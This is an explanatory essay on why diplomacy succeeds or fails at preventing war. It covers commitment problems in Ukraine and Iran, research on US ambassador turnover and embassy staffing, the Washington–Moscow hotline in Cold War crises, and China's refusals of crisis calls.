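Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 despite early and clear American warnings to President Putin. In November 2021 President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to warn Russian leaders against invading. Biden repeated the warning to Putin in a video call in December and by telephone in February, and threatened severe economic sanctions. Before the invasion, Russia denied that it was planning one.

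Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both sides faced a commitment problem because neither could bind itself to keep its promises. In December 2021 Russia demanded a binding guarantee that Ukraine would never join NATO. The alliance had said in 2008 that Ukraine would eventually join, and Western countries were training and arming Ukrainian forces. Even if Biden had promised to keep Ukraine out, a later president could have reversed the decision. Ukraine had at least as much reason to distrust Russia, which had pledged in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and then seized Crimea in 2014. On this reading, Putin attacked because he expected Ukraine to become harder to control each year.

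The rival explanation is that Putin misjudged the war. Russian forces tried to take Kyiv in the first days, which suggests that he expected little resistance. He may also have underestimated how much help Ukraine would get. If he had foreseen years of fighting, he might have accepted less. Biden's warnings could not have corrected his misjudgment of Ukraine's resistance, because many American officials also expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Biden's threat was clear but limited, since he had said publicly that he would not send American troops to fight in Ukraine.

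The two explanations are hard to weigh without Russian records. A third possibility is that Putin was set on ruling Ukraine, in which case a guarantee about NATO might not have satisfied him. In 2021 he published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

The United States and Iran began talks about Iran's nuclear programme in April 2025, with Oman as mediator. By June they disagreed mainly about enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for power plants or, taken further, material for a bomb. According to Argus Media's *Iran suggests upcoming nuclear talks with US are off* (2025), Iran insisted on continuing enrichment for civilian use, while American officials seemed determined to allow none. On 12 June Oman confirmed that the next round would be in Muscat on 15 June. Israel attacked Iran early on 13 June, killing commanders and scientists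 and bombing nuclear sites.

Oman then announced that the talks would not take place. FBC News' *Sunday's U.S.-Iran nuclear talks cancelled* (2025) quoted an American official who hoped that "the Iranians will come to the table soon." Later that month the United States itself bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

Israel said it attacked to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, which fits the logic of preventive war. Once Iran had a bomb, attacking it would have been much more dangerous, so Israel would have had little way to enforce an Iranian promise. Israel also was not a party to the talks between the United States and Iran, and an American assurance to Iran could not commit it. Iran's foreign ministry claimed that Israel could not have attacked without American permission. Washington denied being complicit, as Cyprus Mail's *Iran says nuclear talks with US meaningless after Israel attack*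 (2025) reported.

Private information still mattered, because Iran said its enrichment was purely civilian, while Israel accused it of secretly working towards a weapon. If Iran had no such plans and could have proved it, Israel would have had much less reason for a preventive attack. But preventing Iran from getting a weapon may not have been Israel's only aim. The Times of Israel's *Iran cancels next round of nuclear talks with US after Israeli strikes* (2025) reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu also urged Iranians to rise against their leaders. If Israel also wanted to overthrow Iran's government, proof that Iran was not building a weapon would have mattered less.

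The same thing happened eight months later. American and Iranian officials finished a round of talks in Geneva on 26 February 2026, during one of the largest American military build-ups in the region since 2003. Oman's foreign minister reported "significant progress" and said the two sides would discuss technical details in Vienna the following week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). President Trump had given Iran 15 days to reach a deal, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, before the deadline.

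Misjudgement looks more important in this second war. Diplomats familiar with the talks said that American negotiators had misunderstood Iran's offer, which included suspending enrichment for several years. On 11 February, Netanyahu told Trump that Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil exports. In May, Trump was still talking about when the strait might reopen. But the two governments also disagreed about what to negotiate, and a better understanding of Iran's nuclear offer would not have settled that disagreement. Washington wanted limits on Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, while Iran would discuss only its nuclear programme.

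### What talks can still do

Talks can reduce a commitment problem if they produce arrangements that make a promise easier to check or less tempting to break. Inspections can do this for secret weapons programmes. In the example of the hidden weapon, inspectors would prevent a war if they lowered the stronger state's suspicion from 20% to 10%. Negotiators work hard to settle how often inspectors may visit and how much notice they must give, because discovering a violation is of little use if it is too late to act on it.

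Limits on weapons can also prevent the shift in power, and a rising state may gain by accepting them. In the original two-year example, if the rising state agreed to restrict its forces so that the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 0.9 to 0.7, it could give the declining state the whole prize this year and 0.75 of it next year. The declining state would get 1.75 in total, more than it expects from war. The rising state would get 0.25, more than the 0.10 it expects from war now, and it would have no reason to break the deal next year, when fighting would be worth only 0.20. Fearon suggests that European powers once did something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains.

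The limits in an agreement must be hard to reverse. Inspectors could check whether Iran was keeping the 2015 nuclear agreement, but they had no power to keep the United States in it. Exchanging concessions in stages gives each government a reason to continue, because a government that stops loses the remaining benefits.

Whichever of Israel and Egypt holds the Sinai Peninsula is in a strong position to attack the other. Under their 1979 peace treaty, Israel withdrew from the peninsula in stages until 1982, Egypt accepted limits on the forces it could station there, and international observers monitored compliance. These terms let Israel give back the territory without relying only on Egypt's promise never to invade from it.

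## What the data show about ambassadors, embassies and talks

Israel and Egypt made peace through long negotiations, but one success cannot show how often diplomacy prevents conflict. Comparisons between states that exchange ambassadors and states that do not are hard to interpret, because governments open embassies where relations are good and trade is promising, and close them when relations sour.

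### Why embassies and peace go together

Suppose there are 1,000 friendly pairs of states and 1,000 hostile pairs. Over a decade, 2% of the friendly pairs and 20% of the hostile pairs have an armed clash, and embassies make no difference to either figure. Ambassadors serve in 900 of the friendly pairs but only 300 of the hostile ones.

| | Pairs | Pairs that clash | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ambassadors | 1,200 | 78 | 6.5% |
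| Without ambassadors | 800 | 142 | about 18% |

In this example, pairs of states without ambassadors clash almost three times as often as pairs with them, even though the embassies have no effect on conflict. The opposite bias can also occur. Governments often start talks because war seems likely, which can make diplomacy seem to increase the risk of war.

*Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (Malis 2021) gives a recent example of why ambassadors' effects are hard to measure. In his first week in office in 2017, President Trump demanded the resignation of every politically appointed US ambassador, with no replacements ready. A year later, 57 posts were still empty. But Trump was changing much else in American foreign policy at the same time, so observers could not isolate the effect of the vacancies.

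### Ambassadors who leave on schedule

Malis looked for changes of ambassador that were unrelated to the state of relations. The US State Department normally moves its ambassadors after three years. The president must then nominate a successor, the Senate confirm the choice and the host government accept it, so there is nearly always a gap, with a median of 103 days. During the gap, a career diplomat called a *chargé d'affaires* runs the embassy.

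He collected the dates of US ambassadors' service worldwide from 1960 to 2014, and counted a turnover in any year when a post was vacant, however briefly. He then checked whether the United States and the host country entered a new *militarized interstate dispute* that year. This standard unit in conflict data is an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. He also looked at US exports to the host country.

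Among countries with normal diplomatic relations, new disputes began in 1.90% of turnover years and 0.97% of other years. Including countries without normal relations raises the figure for turnover years to 3.31%, probably in large part because countries withdraw their diplomats during serious quarrels. Malis therefore left those countries out of his main analysis.

Politics can affect when an ambassador leaves, even when relations are normal. A president may recall an ambassador in protest, or keep one in place because a conflict looks likely. Malis therefore used the date each ambassador arrived. An ambassador who arrived in 2000 is due to leave in 2003, and the officials who made the appointment are unlikely to have anticipated a dispute in 2003. An arrival three years earlier raised the chance of a turnover by about 25 percentage points. Malis compared countries with and without such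 an arrival, adjusted for differences such as trade and alliances, and scaled up the result to estimate the effect of the turnover itself.

| Effect of a turnover | Ordinary regression | Estimate from scheduled rotation | Approximate 95% range for the rotation estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new dispute that year | +0.9 points | +2.2 points | just above 0 to 4.4 points |
| US exports that year | −2.3% | −10% | −2% to −17% |

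These figures come from the manuscript of February 2021, two months before the journal *International Organization* published the article.

A new dispute begins in only about 1.4% of the country-years in the sample, so an increase of 2.2 percentage points is large. The estimate is also very uncertain because the sample contains just 86 country-years with a new dispute. The range runs from almost no effect to twice the estimate. Among countries that had at least one dispute with the United States in the period, the estimated increase is 14.6 percentage points, with similar uncertainty.

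If officials were timing appointments to suit future relations, an ambassador's arrival should also predict disputes two or four years later. Malis found an effect only three years later, when the ambassador was due to leave, which suggests that they were not. An arrival three years earlier also usually means that the embassy has had fewer recent vacancies and a more experienced ambassador. Both should improve relations, so any effect they have would make the harm from turnover look smaller than it is.

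The effect on disputes seems to come mostly from the departure of career diplomats. It is smaller and statistically unclear when political appointees leave, who are often friends or supporters of the president. The data don't show whether this is because political appointees are less useful or because presidents send them to countries where the choice of ambassador matters less.

### Peru, 1969

John Wesley Jones, the American ambassador to Peru from 1963, spent years keeping two quarrels under control. Peru claimed the sea up to 200 miles from its coast, while the United States recognised only three miles. When Peru detained an American fishing boat, someone from the embassy went to the port and settled the matter quietly. Peru also wanted to nationalise an American-owned oil company without compensation, and Jones pushed in Washington to use aid as an incentive for a settlement. After a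 military coup in October 1968, many in Congress wanted to suspend aid and break off relations, but Jones persuaded the Johnson administration to recognise the new government.

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the White House told Jones that he would soon be leaving. Peru's new ruler, General Velasco, had been eager to explain himself to Jones after the coup, but now he avoided any serious discussion. Peru had seized the oil company's refinery, and American cuts to aid and sugar imports were due to take effect on 9 April. The Peruvians wanted to negotiate with a personal representative of Nixon who had real authority.

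On 13 February the Peruvian navy fired on and seized two American fishing boats. The next day Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, suggested sending an emissary, and Nixon soon appointed John Irwin, an influential Republican lawyer. Jones had warned in January that sanctions would strengthen the military government, but Washington ignored the warning until Irwin gave almost the same advice in April. It then put off the sanctions.

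The change of president complicates the case because, as Malis acknowledges, Nixon might have ignored Jones even if he had kept him in Lima. This is less of a problem for the statistical results, which compare countries within the same year and so under the same president.

Malis also points out that Peru had four militarized disputes with the United States over its waters after the Second World War, three of which coincided with a change of American ambassador. Three of Canada's four fishing disputes between 1979 and 1997 did too. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because turnovers occur in about 43% of the country-years in his sample. At that rate, at least three of four disputes would coincide with a turnover by chance about one time in five.

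### Influence in Washington

When an American ambassador leaves, the embassy stays open. The chargé d'affaires who takes over has the same legal authority, nearly all the other staff remain, and the host country keeps its own embassy in Washington. Both governments can still send each other clear messages, so turnover is unlikely to cause disputes simply by interrupting communication.

Malis argues that the two countries lose an advocate inside the American government. Other officials have other priorities, and the ambassador is usually the most willing to make concessions for good relations with the host. In October 2000, after al-Qaeda bombed the USS *Cole* in Yemen, FBI agents arrived in such force that they alarmed the Yemenis. Ambassador Barbara Bodine insisted on fewer agents with smaller weapons, and eventually barred the chief investigator from the country. A chargé could legally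 have done the same, but acting officials tend to avoid fights with other agencies, and they have less access to decision-makers.

This weakens any promise the embassy makes. A host government that fears a cut in aid may wait if an established ambassador promises to get the decision changed, but it has less reason to wait if the promise comes from someone who will leave in two months and whom the White House does not consult. Malis calls this a commitment problem, although here the doubt is about an official's influence rather than a future shift in power.

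Peru fits this account well. The Peruvians understood American policy on fishing and expropriation. They wanted to deal with someone who could change it, and seizing the boats seems to have helped them do that.

In Egypt, miscommunication may have mattered more. The American ambassador left in June 1964, and his successor, Lucius Battle, did not arrive until late September. An agreement on American food aid, which supplied more than half of Egypt's wheat, was about to expire, and talks on renewing it had not begun. Battle pressed Washington from November to continue the aid, but he had not yet held a substantive meeting with President Nasser, who may not have known about his efforts. In December the Egyptian air force shot down an American oil company's plane, killing two people, and Nasser gave a furious speech against American pressure. If he and Battle had talked earlier, Nasser might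 have learned that the ambassador was on his side about the aid.

The case for influence in Washington rests mainly on histories like these, because the statistics show that turnover matters but not why. Even so, Malis's work is better evidence that standing diplomacy helps keep the peace than that unclear messages cause conflict. He compares embassies that have an experienced ambassador with embassies in transition, never with having no embassy, so his evidence is about experienced ambassadors rather than embassies themselves. His data also count incidents as minor as the seizure of a fishing boat as disputes, so they don't show that ambassadors prevent wars.

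### Embassy staff and a distracted president

If diplomats want cooperation more than their superiors do, they should achieve more of it when their superiors are busy. Malis and Thrall (2025) tested this in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation*, using data on American embassies in 165 countries from 1989 to 2016. They counted the executive agreements the United States signed with each country. These agreements are binding under international law but do not need Senate approval. Most are routine. The defence agreements, for example, mainly cover matters such as equipment, training and sharing information.

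Selection is a problem here too, because large economies and close partners get bigger embassies with more experienced staff. Malis and Thrall therefore looked at how the advantage of a well-staffed embassy changes when the president is running for re-election and has less time for foreign policy. For example, large embassies might normally sign 0.7 agreements every six months and small ones 0.4. Friendlier relations could explain the 0.3 gap. But if the gap widens to 0.5 just before an election, friendlier relations are a poor explanation for the extra 0.2, unless relations with the countries that host large embassies also improve then.

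The gap did widen in a re-election period, when an embassy with about seven more officers than another signed 0.17 to 0.20 more agreements, on top of any difference at other times. This is a large effect, since the average is 0.52 agreements every six months. Embassies whose senior staff had longer careers, or more experience in the region, also gained more. How long those staff had been in their current post made no clear difference, which is a little surprising if diplomats are valuable for the local relationships they build.

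The increase did not come from agreements on subjects like trade and tax, which are the most likely to please voters. This is evidence against the explanation that presidents want more deals to show voters before an election. The increase also did not appear at the end of a president's second term, when an outgoing administration has most reason to lock in its policies. The main weakness is that the period covers only four re-election campaigns, in 1992, 1996, 2004 and 2012.

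Paul Gardner, an American diplomat who served in Indonesia in the early 1970s, thought the embassy there could run a good policy because the White House was preoccupied with Vietnam. His account and the data both suggest that embassies produce cooperation that leaders would have been too busy to arrange themselves. Malis and Thrall did not study whether those agreements make armed conflict less likely.

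### Why a host government might believe an ambassador

In *Delegated Diplomacy* (2023), Lindsey argues that the most effective ambassador sympathises with the host country more than his own government does. Because the host knows this, it believes what he says and tells him more.

An ambassador's sympathy for the host country makes his warnings believable even when they are only words. In an invented example, a false threat would win his own country a concession worth 10 and make the host lose 20. An ambassador who cared only about his own country would make the threat. One who gave the host's losses 60% of the weight of his own country's gains would value it at 10 − 12 = −2 and refuse. The host can therefore believe his threats. He would still deliver a true warning, because both countries would suffer if the host ignored it.

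*Review Essay 516* (Spokojny, 2023), a largely favourable review by a former American diplomat, describes Lindsey's two main cases, both from the First World War. Walter Hines Page, the American ambassador in London, had a reputation for loving Britain. British officials trusted him far more than they trusted President Wilson, and Lindsey credits him with helping the two countries avoid a conflict. In Berlin, Ambassador James Gerard mostly repeated Washington's positions. Lindsey argues that a more sympathetic ambassador could have calmed German suspicions, and that the United States and Germany both wanted peace but missed a chance for it because of misunderstandings.

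These cases depend on judgements about what would have happened with a different ambassador. A reviewer in The Foreign Service Journal (2023) did not find Lindsey's cases particularly convincing. Lindsey also used declassified American intelligence briefings and diplomatic records to profile foreign diplomats of the Cold War, and found that leaders are much more likely to send diplomats to countries the diplomats sympathise with. Spokojny points out that this pattern cannot show that sympathetic ambassadors do a better job.

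Ambassadors who sympathize with their host country can lose influence at home. Wilson came to discount Page's advice because he thought Page had become too British. Officials in Berlin had the same complaint about Prince Lichnowsky, whose warnings from London in July 1914 turned out to be right. Malis considers influence at home essential, but the ambassador whom the host trusts most may have the least of it. A sympathetic ambassador can also be wrong about the host, as Nevile Henderson was about Hitler.

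An honest ambassador may not know his own government's plans. In 1941 the Japanese government did not tell its ambassador in Washington, Kichisaburō Nomura, that it was about to attack Pearl Harbor. He went on negotiating in good faith, so his sincerity was not evidence of what Japan intended.

### Talks that serve the war

Governments can also use negotiations to help them fight. The political scientist Eric Min compiled daily data on negotiations in interstate wars since 1816 for *Talking While Fighting* (2020). He found that warring states have negotiated more often since 1945, but that talks have become a much weaker sign that a war is about to end. He links the change to growing international pressure for peace. In *Words of War* (2025), he argues that a government may agree to talks to satisfy outsiders, blame the enemy for continuing the war, or gain time to regroup.

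The first Arab–Israeli war shows how much one side can gain from a pause in fighting. A four-week United Nations truce began on 11 June 1948. Its terms barred both sides from bringing in weapons, but Israel imported arms from Czechoslovakia and enlarged its army. When fighting resumed in July, Israel was much stronger and quickly took more territory.

A state may agree to talks only so that it can rearm, and a government that trusts it may become less wary at the wrong moment. Saddam Hussein's promise of talks with Kuwait made the American ambassador less wary in this way in July 1990, before any fighting had begun.

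Min's figures do not prove that most failed talks were insincere, because outside pressure might lead sincere governments to negotiate earlier, when their terms are still too far apart for a deal. His evidence is also about states already at war, where a few weeks without fighting can be a large advantage. An ambassador's regular meetings with a foreign ministry give neither side a comparable advantage. A sudden offer of talks during a crisis, while troops are moving, deserves more suspicion than those meetings do.

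### How far the results apply to equal rivals

The countries that most influence the rotation estimate are mostly weak and get little attention from the president. They average 0.001 on a standard index of military capabilities, compared with 0.006 for the whole sample, and presidents visited them about half as often. Ambassadors have the most room to shape policy in such countries, so Malis's estimate probably overstates what an ambassador can do in the capital of a major rival.

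The Soviet Union contributes nothing to the rotation result, because no American ambassador in Moscow after the Second World War served a standard three-year term. Malis also doubts that an American ambassador there could have had much influence over relations during the Cold War. Nixon and Kissinger did much of their business with Moscow through Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, and kept their own ambassador uninformed. When Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow in April 1972, Jacob Beam, the American ambassador there, did not know he was in the city. A vacancy in Beam's post might have made little difference to those talks, though Dobrynin's long service in Washington shows that an ambassador can matter in relations between equals if leaders choose to use him.

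The data are also thinnest for the periods when relations were worst. Malis excluded periods of broken or disrupted relations, including Cuba throughout, Iran from 1979, and China in 1995 and 1996, when Beijing and Washington were quarrelling over a visit by Taiwan's president. He had good statistical reasons, since an ambassador's absence during such a quarrel can't be treated as routine. But because of these exclusions, his results provide little evidence about whether an embassy helps during a serious confrontation.

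Few countries rotate their ambassadors as quickly as the United States does or leave posts vacant for as long. Internal politics may also work differently in other governments. Where the leader personally controls relations with a rival, an ambassador may have no agencies to win over and no authority to bargain.

Ambassadors may therefore have the least influence in the relationships where a dispute would be most dangerous. Even a small reduction in risk would be valuable between nuclear powers, but a study like Malis's could not detect it because there are too few such pairs and too few changes of ambassador between them.

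## How hotlines and notification agreements have worked in crises

Governments invented hotlines for relationships in which ambassadors seem to have the least influence. Washington and Moscow agreed to build the first one in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a private letter suggesting that he would do so if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. American officials needed more than 12 hours to receive and translate it, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013). The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that a Western Union messenger collected his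 coded telegrams, and that the embassy could only hope he would not stop on the way.

The next morning Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to guess which letter to answer, and *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes them basing decisions on speculation about what Moscow wanted. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, he announced it on the radio because that was the quickest way to reach Kennedy.

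Both sides also used private contacts, with mixed results. Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer, had carried messages to the president's brother Robert for over a year, but the Kennedys no longer trusted him because he had passed on assurances that Soviet arms in Cuba were defensive. On 26 October the KGB's chief in Washington discussed a settlement over lunch with John Scali, a television reporter. American officials thought this was an official offer, although Soviet records later suggested that the KGB man had acted on his own. The most important contact came on the evening of 27 October, when Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months if Moscow kept the promise secret. Historians disagree about how much this promise mattered, because Khrushchev may have decided to withdraw before he heard of it.

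Faster letters between the leaders would not have removed every danger in the Cuban missile crisis. The US Navy dropped small practice charges to force Soviet submarines to the surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals it would use, but the submarine commanders apparently never received the description. One commander, whose submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, reportedly considered firing it because he thought he was under attack.

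### The line between Washington and Moscow

The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had proposed to American officials in 1958 that Washington and Moscow set up a direct line, but talks about it stalled until after the crisis. The United States formally proposed the line on 12 December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed an agreement on 20 June. The line opened on 30 August. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step" towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation.

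The *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963) sets out how the hotline between Washington and Moscow worked. Teleprinters exchanged messages over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and translated what it received. The hotline also depended on the embassies, which delivered the code tapes that each government prepared for its own messages. Both governments promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to their leaders.

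Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, explain that the hotline's planners rejected a telephone because they feared hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, awkward phrasing and mistranslation. Text gave leaders time to think. It also suited the Soviet system, because the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, could discuss a reply before sending it.

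Engineers have since replaced most of the hotline's equipment. The two governments agreed in 1971 to add satellites, which came into service in 1978. Fax machines followed in the 1980s and email in 2008. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1984) notes that fax allowed leaders to exchange maps and charts. But Desmond Ball, a specialist in nuclear strategy, concluded in 1991 that the hotline would not survive a strategic nuclear exchange, so leaders could not count on it to end one.

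### The Six-Day War of 1967

Historians can follow the hotline message by message in only one crisis, the war of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet Union supported Egypt and Syria, and the United States was friendly to Israel. Tension had been rising since mid-May, when Moscow gave Egypt a false report that Israeli troops were massing near Syria. Egypt then expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged letters through ordinary diplomatic channels in late May but did not use the hotline before the war began.

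Kosygin's first message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June, about six hours after Israel attacked. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, it was the first substantive message since the hotline opened. It called for an end to the fighting and asked Johnson to influence Israel. Simon and Simon think that Soviet officials may have drafted it before the war to gain time for the Arab states. They point out that it mentioned fighting only between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours, but concede that Soviet leaders may not have known this. Surviving records do not establish what the Soviets intended. The message probably changed little either way, because the US Secretary of State had already written to his Soviet counterpart.

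On 6 June, Johnson complained on the hotline that Soviet newspapers were accusing American aircraft of taking part in the war. He told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are." American diplomats had already made this complaint through normal channels, with little effect. This time Soviet officials checked with their own ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed Johnson's account, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. This suggests that the hotline made the complaint harder to ignore, although a president's complaint would carry more weight than a diplomat's through any channel. Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported, so American officials went on rebutting the charge.

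The hotline was much less useful for negotiating. The two governments worked out a ceasefire resolution at the United Nations in New York, where the Soviet delegation was waiting for instructions from Moscow. A deputy foreign minister finally telephoned New York on an open line to say that new orders were coming. Kosygin later used the hotline to tell Johnson, who already knew, that the delegates had agreed.

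On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, killing 34 people. Johnson told Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. American diplomats gave the same explanation through the embassies, but Kosygin heard it first on the hotline. This exchange is the clearest success in the record, and it concerned a military movement that neither government wanted the other to misread.

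On 10 June, Israeli troops were advancing into Syria despite a ceasefire. Kosygin warned Johnson that if Israel did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would take action, "including military," and that this could lead to a clash between the superpowers. Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria but made no threat in reply. He told Kosygin that Israel had accepted the ceasefire and was about to stop. The two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours, and the fighting ended that day.

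Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this point. Because it was so fast, leaders also had to act before slower sources could inform them. A KGB officer was told to find out over lunch how the United States would respond to Soviet intervention, but the lunch took place too late to matter. But the hotline's speed also let Johnson answer the Soviet threat with news about Israel before Soviet leaders carried it out. By then Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop, so the war might have ended that day without the messages.

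Johnson later praised Kosygin for starting the exchange and said it had eased the situation. Simon and Simon only partly agree, because Soviet leaders also used the hotline to threaten, assign blame and perhaps play for time.

### October 1973 and other Cold War uses

There is less evidence about how the hotline was used in the next Arab–Israeli war, in 1973. After a ceasefire on 22 October, Israeli troops kept advancing and cut off an Egyptian army near Suez. On 23 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Nixon over the hotline, and Nixon promised to make Israel stop.

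Brezhnev sent the most dangerous message of the crisis without using the hotline. On the evening of 24 October, Dobrynin telephoned Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, and read him a letter in which Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together. Brezhnev added that the Soviet Union might otherwise have to consider acting alone. American officials raised the alert level of their forces around the world that night. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's meetings, later wrote that the alert surprised its members and that they had not intended to send an army. The Politburo chose not to respond to the alert. The United States pressed Israel to let supplies through to the trapped Egyptians, and the danger passed.

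If Israelyan is right, American leaders received Brezhnev's letter quickly but read it as a firmer threat than he meant. A better hotline would not have corrected that mistake or the next one, when they answered with an alert that was also hard to interpret and did not use the existing hotline to explain it.

Leaders have sometimes used the hotline to apply pressure openly. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he helped draft a hotline message "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent his toughest message as president over the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Simon and Simon count 11 known Cold War episodes in which one side used the hotline, but neither government has published a complete list.

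### Agreements to report and avoid accidents

Leaders choose what to send over the hotline, but notification agreements require some messages. In an agreement signed on 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of certain missile launches. The agreement also named situations in which they would use the hotline, and they signed a separate agreement to improve the hotline the same day.

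The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Incidents at Sea Agreement* on 25 May 1972 to govern encounters between their naval commanders. Their crews had spent years harassing each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with two Soviet warships in two days. The agreement requires captains to keep clear of each other and bans mock attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship. It also provides signals for announcing what a ship is about to do. Naval officers from the two countries meet every year to review incidents.

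Officers on both sides credited the agreement with making dangerous encounters rarer. This is hard to verify because relations were improving at the same time. According to an analysis from the Stimson Center, an American research institute, the Cold War agreements covered roughly equal forces whose ships and aircraft met all over the world. Each navy therefore stood to gain from the same rules. Such rules do little when one side wants a collision. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied that they had a right to sail there.

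In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Staff work there around the clock, mostly sending standard notices that treaties require. Since 1988 these have included at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. The notices have continued even when relations were very bad. In November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and American officials said that Moscow had warned them shortly beforehand through this channel. Russia said that the rules did not oblige it to give notice. The warning did not protect Dnipro, but it lowered the risk that American officers would mistake the launch for a nuclear attack.

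On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier. The notice reached the Russian government but not its early-warning radar crews, who thought the rocket could be a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen, well away from Russia. Specialists disagree about how close Yeltsin came to a decision. The Cold War was over, and Russian leaders had little reason to expect an attack.

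Nobody had lied, and the message reached Russia in plenty of time, but the Russian government failed to pass it on internally. The Soviet government seems to have failed in the same way in 1962 with the American description of submarine signals. A notification agreement can require a foreign ministry to receive a notice, but someone still has to pass it to the people watching the radar.

### Calls that China did not take

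In April 1998, the United States and China announced a telephone link between their presidents. The two countries agreed on a defence line in 2008, added video to it in 2015 and set up a line for cybercrime in 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists crises in which such links, or ordinary telephone calls, failed.

- In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days.
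- In April 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. China's foreign ministry waited 12 hours before it answered the American ambassador.
- In August 2022 the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. The American defence secretary and the country's top general could not reach their Chinese counterparts.
- In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refused a call from Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary.

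China chose to stay silent in the balloon case. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reports that China's defence ministry confirmed Wei had declined the call and said the United States had not created "the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. A commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, argues that a quick call could have solved the problem. That might be true of a call in the first days, when American diplomats asked about the balloon and got no reply. Austin's call came too late to solve it, because the US Secretary of State had already put off a visit to Beijing.

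A call in the autumn of 2020 went better. American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned his Chinese counterpart and said that no attack was coming. Lawfare reports that he also promised to call before any attack. Milley could have said the same things even if an attack had been planned, but he may have been more convincing because retired officers and scholars had already passed China's worries to the Pentagon through unofficial contacts, so he could address a specific fear.

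### Why a government may refuse to answer

One reason is slow decision-making. Fortune (2023) describes a Chinese system in which political leaders consult at length and generals have no authority to improvise with a foreign rival. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who talks to foreigners could face charges of foreign influence. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes a procedure in which a call must be requested, agreed to and scheduled in separate steps, with a 48-hour window for a response, so a caller in an emergency may not get an immediate answer.

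Another reason is that answering may seem like a concession. China objects to American spy flights and naval patrols near its coast. If its generals promptly helped smooth over each accident, they would make those patrols safer and might seem to accept them. Chinese strategists compare hotlines to seatbelts for drivers who speed. Wei faced a similar problem in 2023, because a friendly conversation with Austin could have made him seem to accept the decision to shoot down the balloon.

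Governments can also use silence as pressure. Wang Xue of Nanjing University, quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, writes that China refuses and delays calls in order to show resolve. The other government is left uncertain and may offer more to end the wait. In 2001 China held the spy plane's 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" about the Chinese pilot's death. But holding the crew also put pressure on the United States, so the case isn't evidence that silence alone would have worked.

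The Jamestown Foundation infers that an unanswered call means Chinese leaders see no immediate danger of escalation, and that an answered one means they do. This fits what happened in 2020 and 2023, but relying on it would be risky, because leaders can also stay silent when they are angry or still arguing about what to say. The risk analyst Christian Ruhl has proposed a text line that would let an official acknowledge a message without replying. The sender would at least know the message had arrived, and the leadership would have time to consult, as the Politburo did with the teleprinter.

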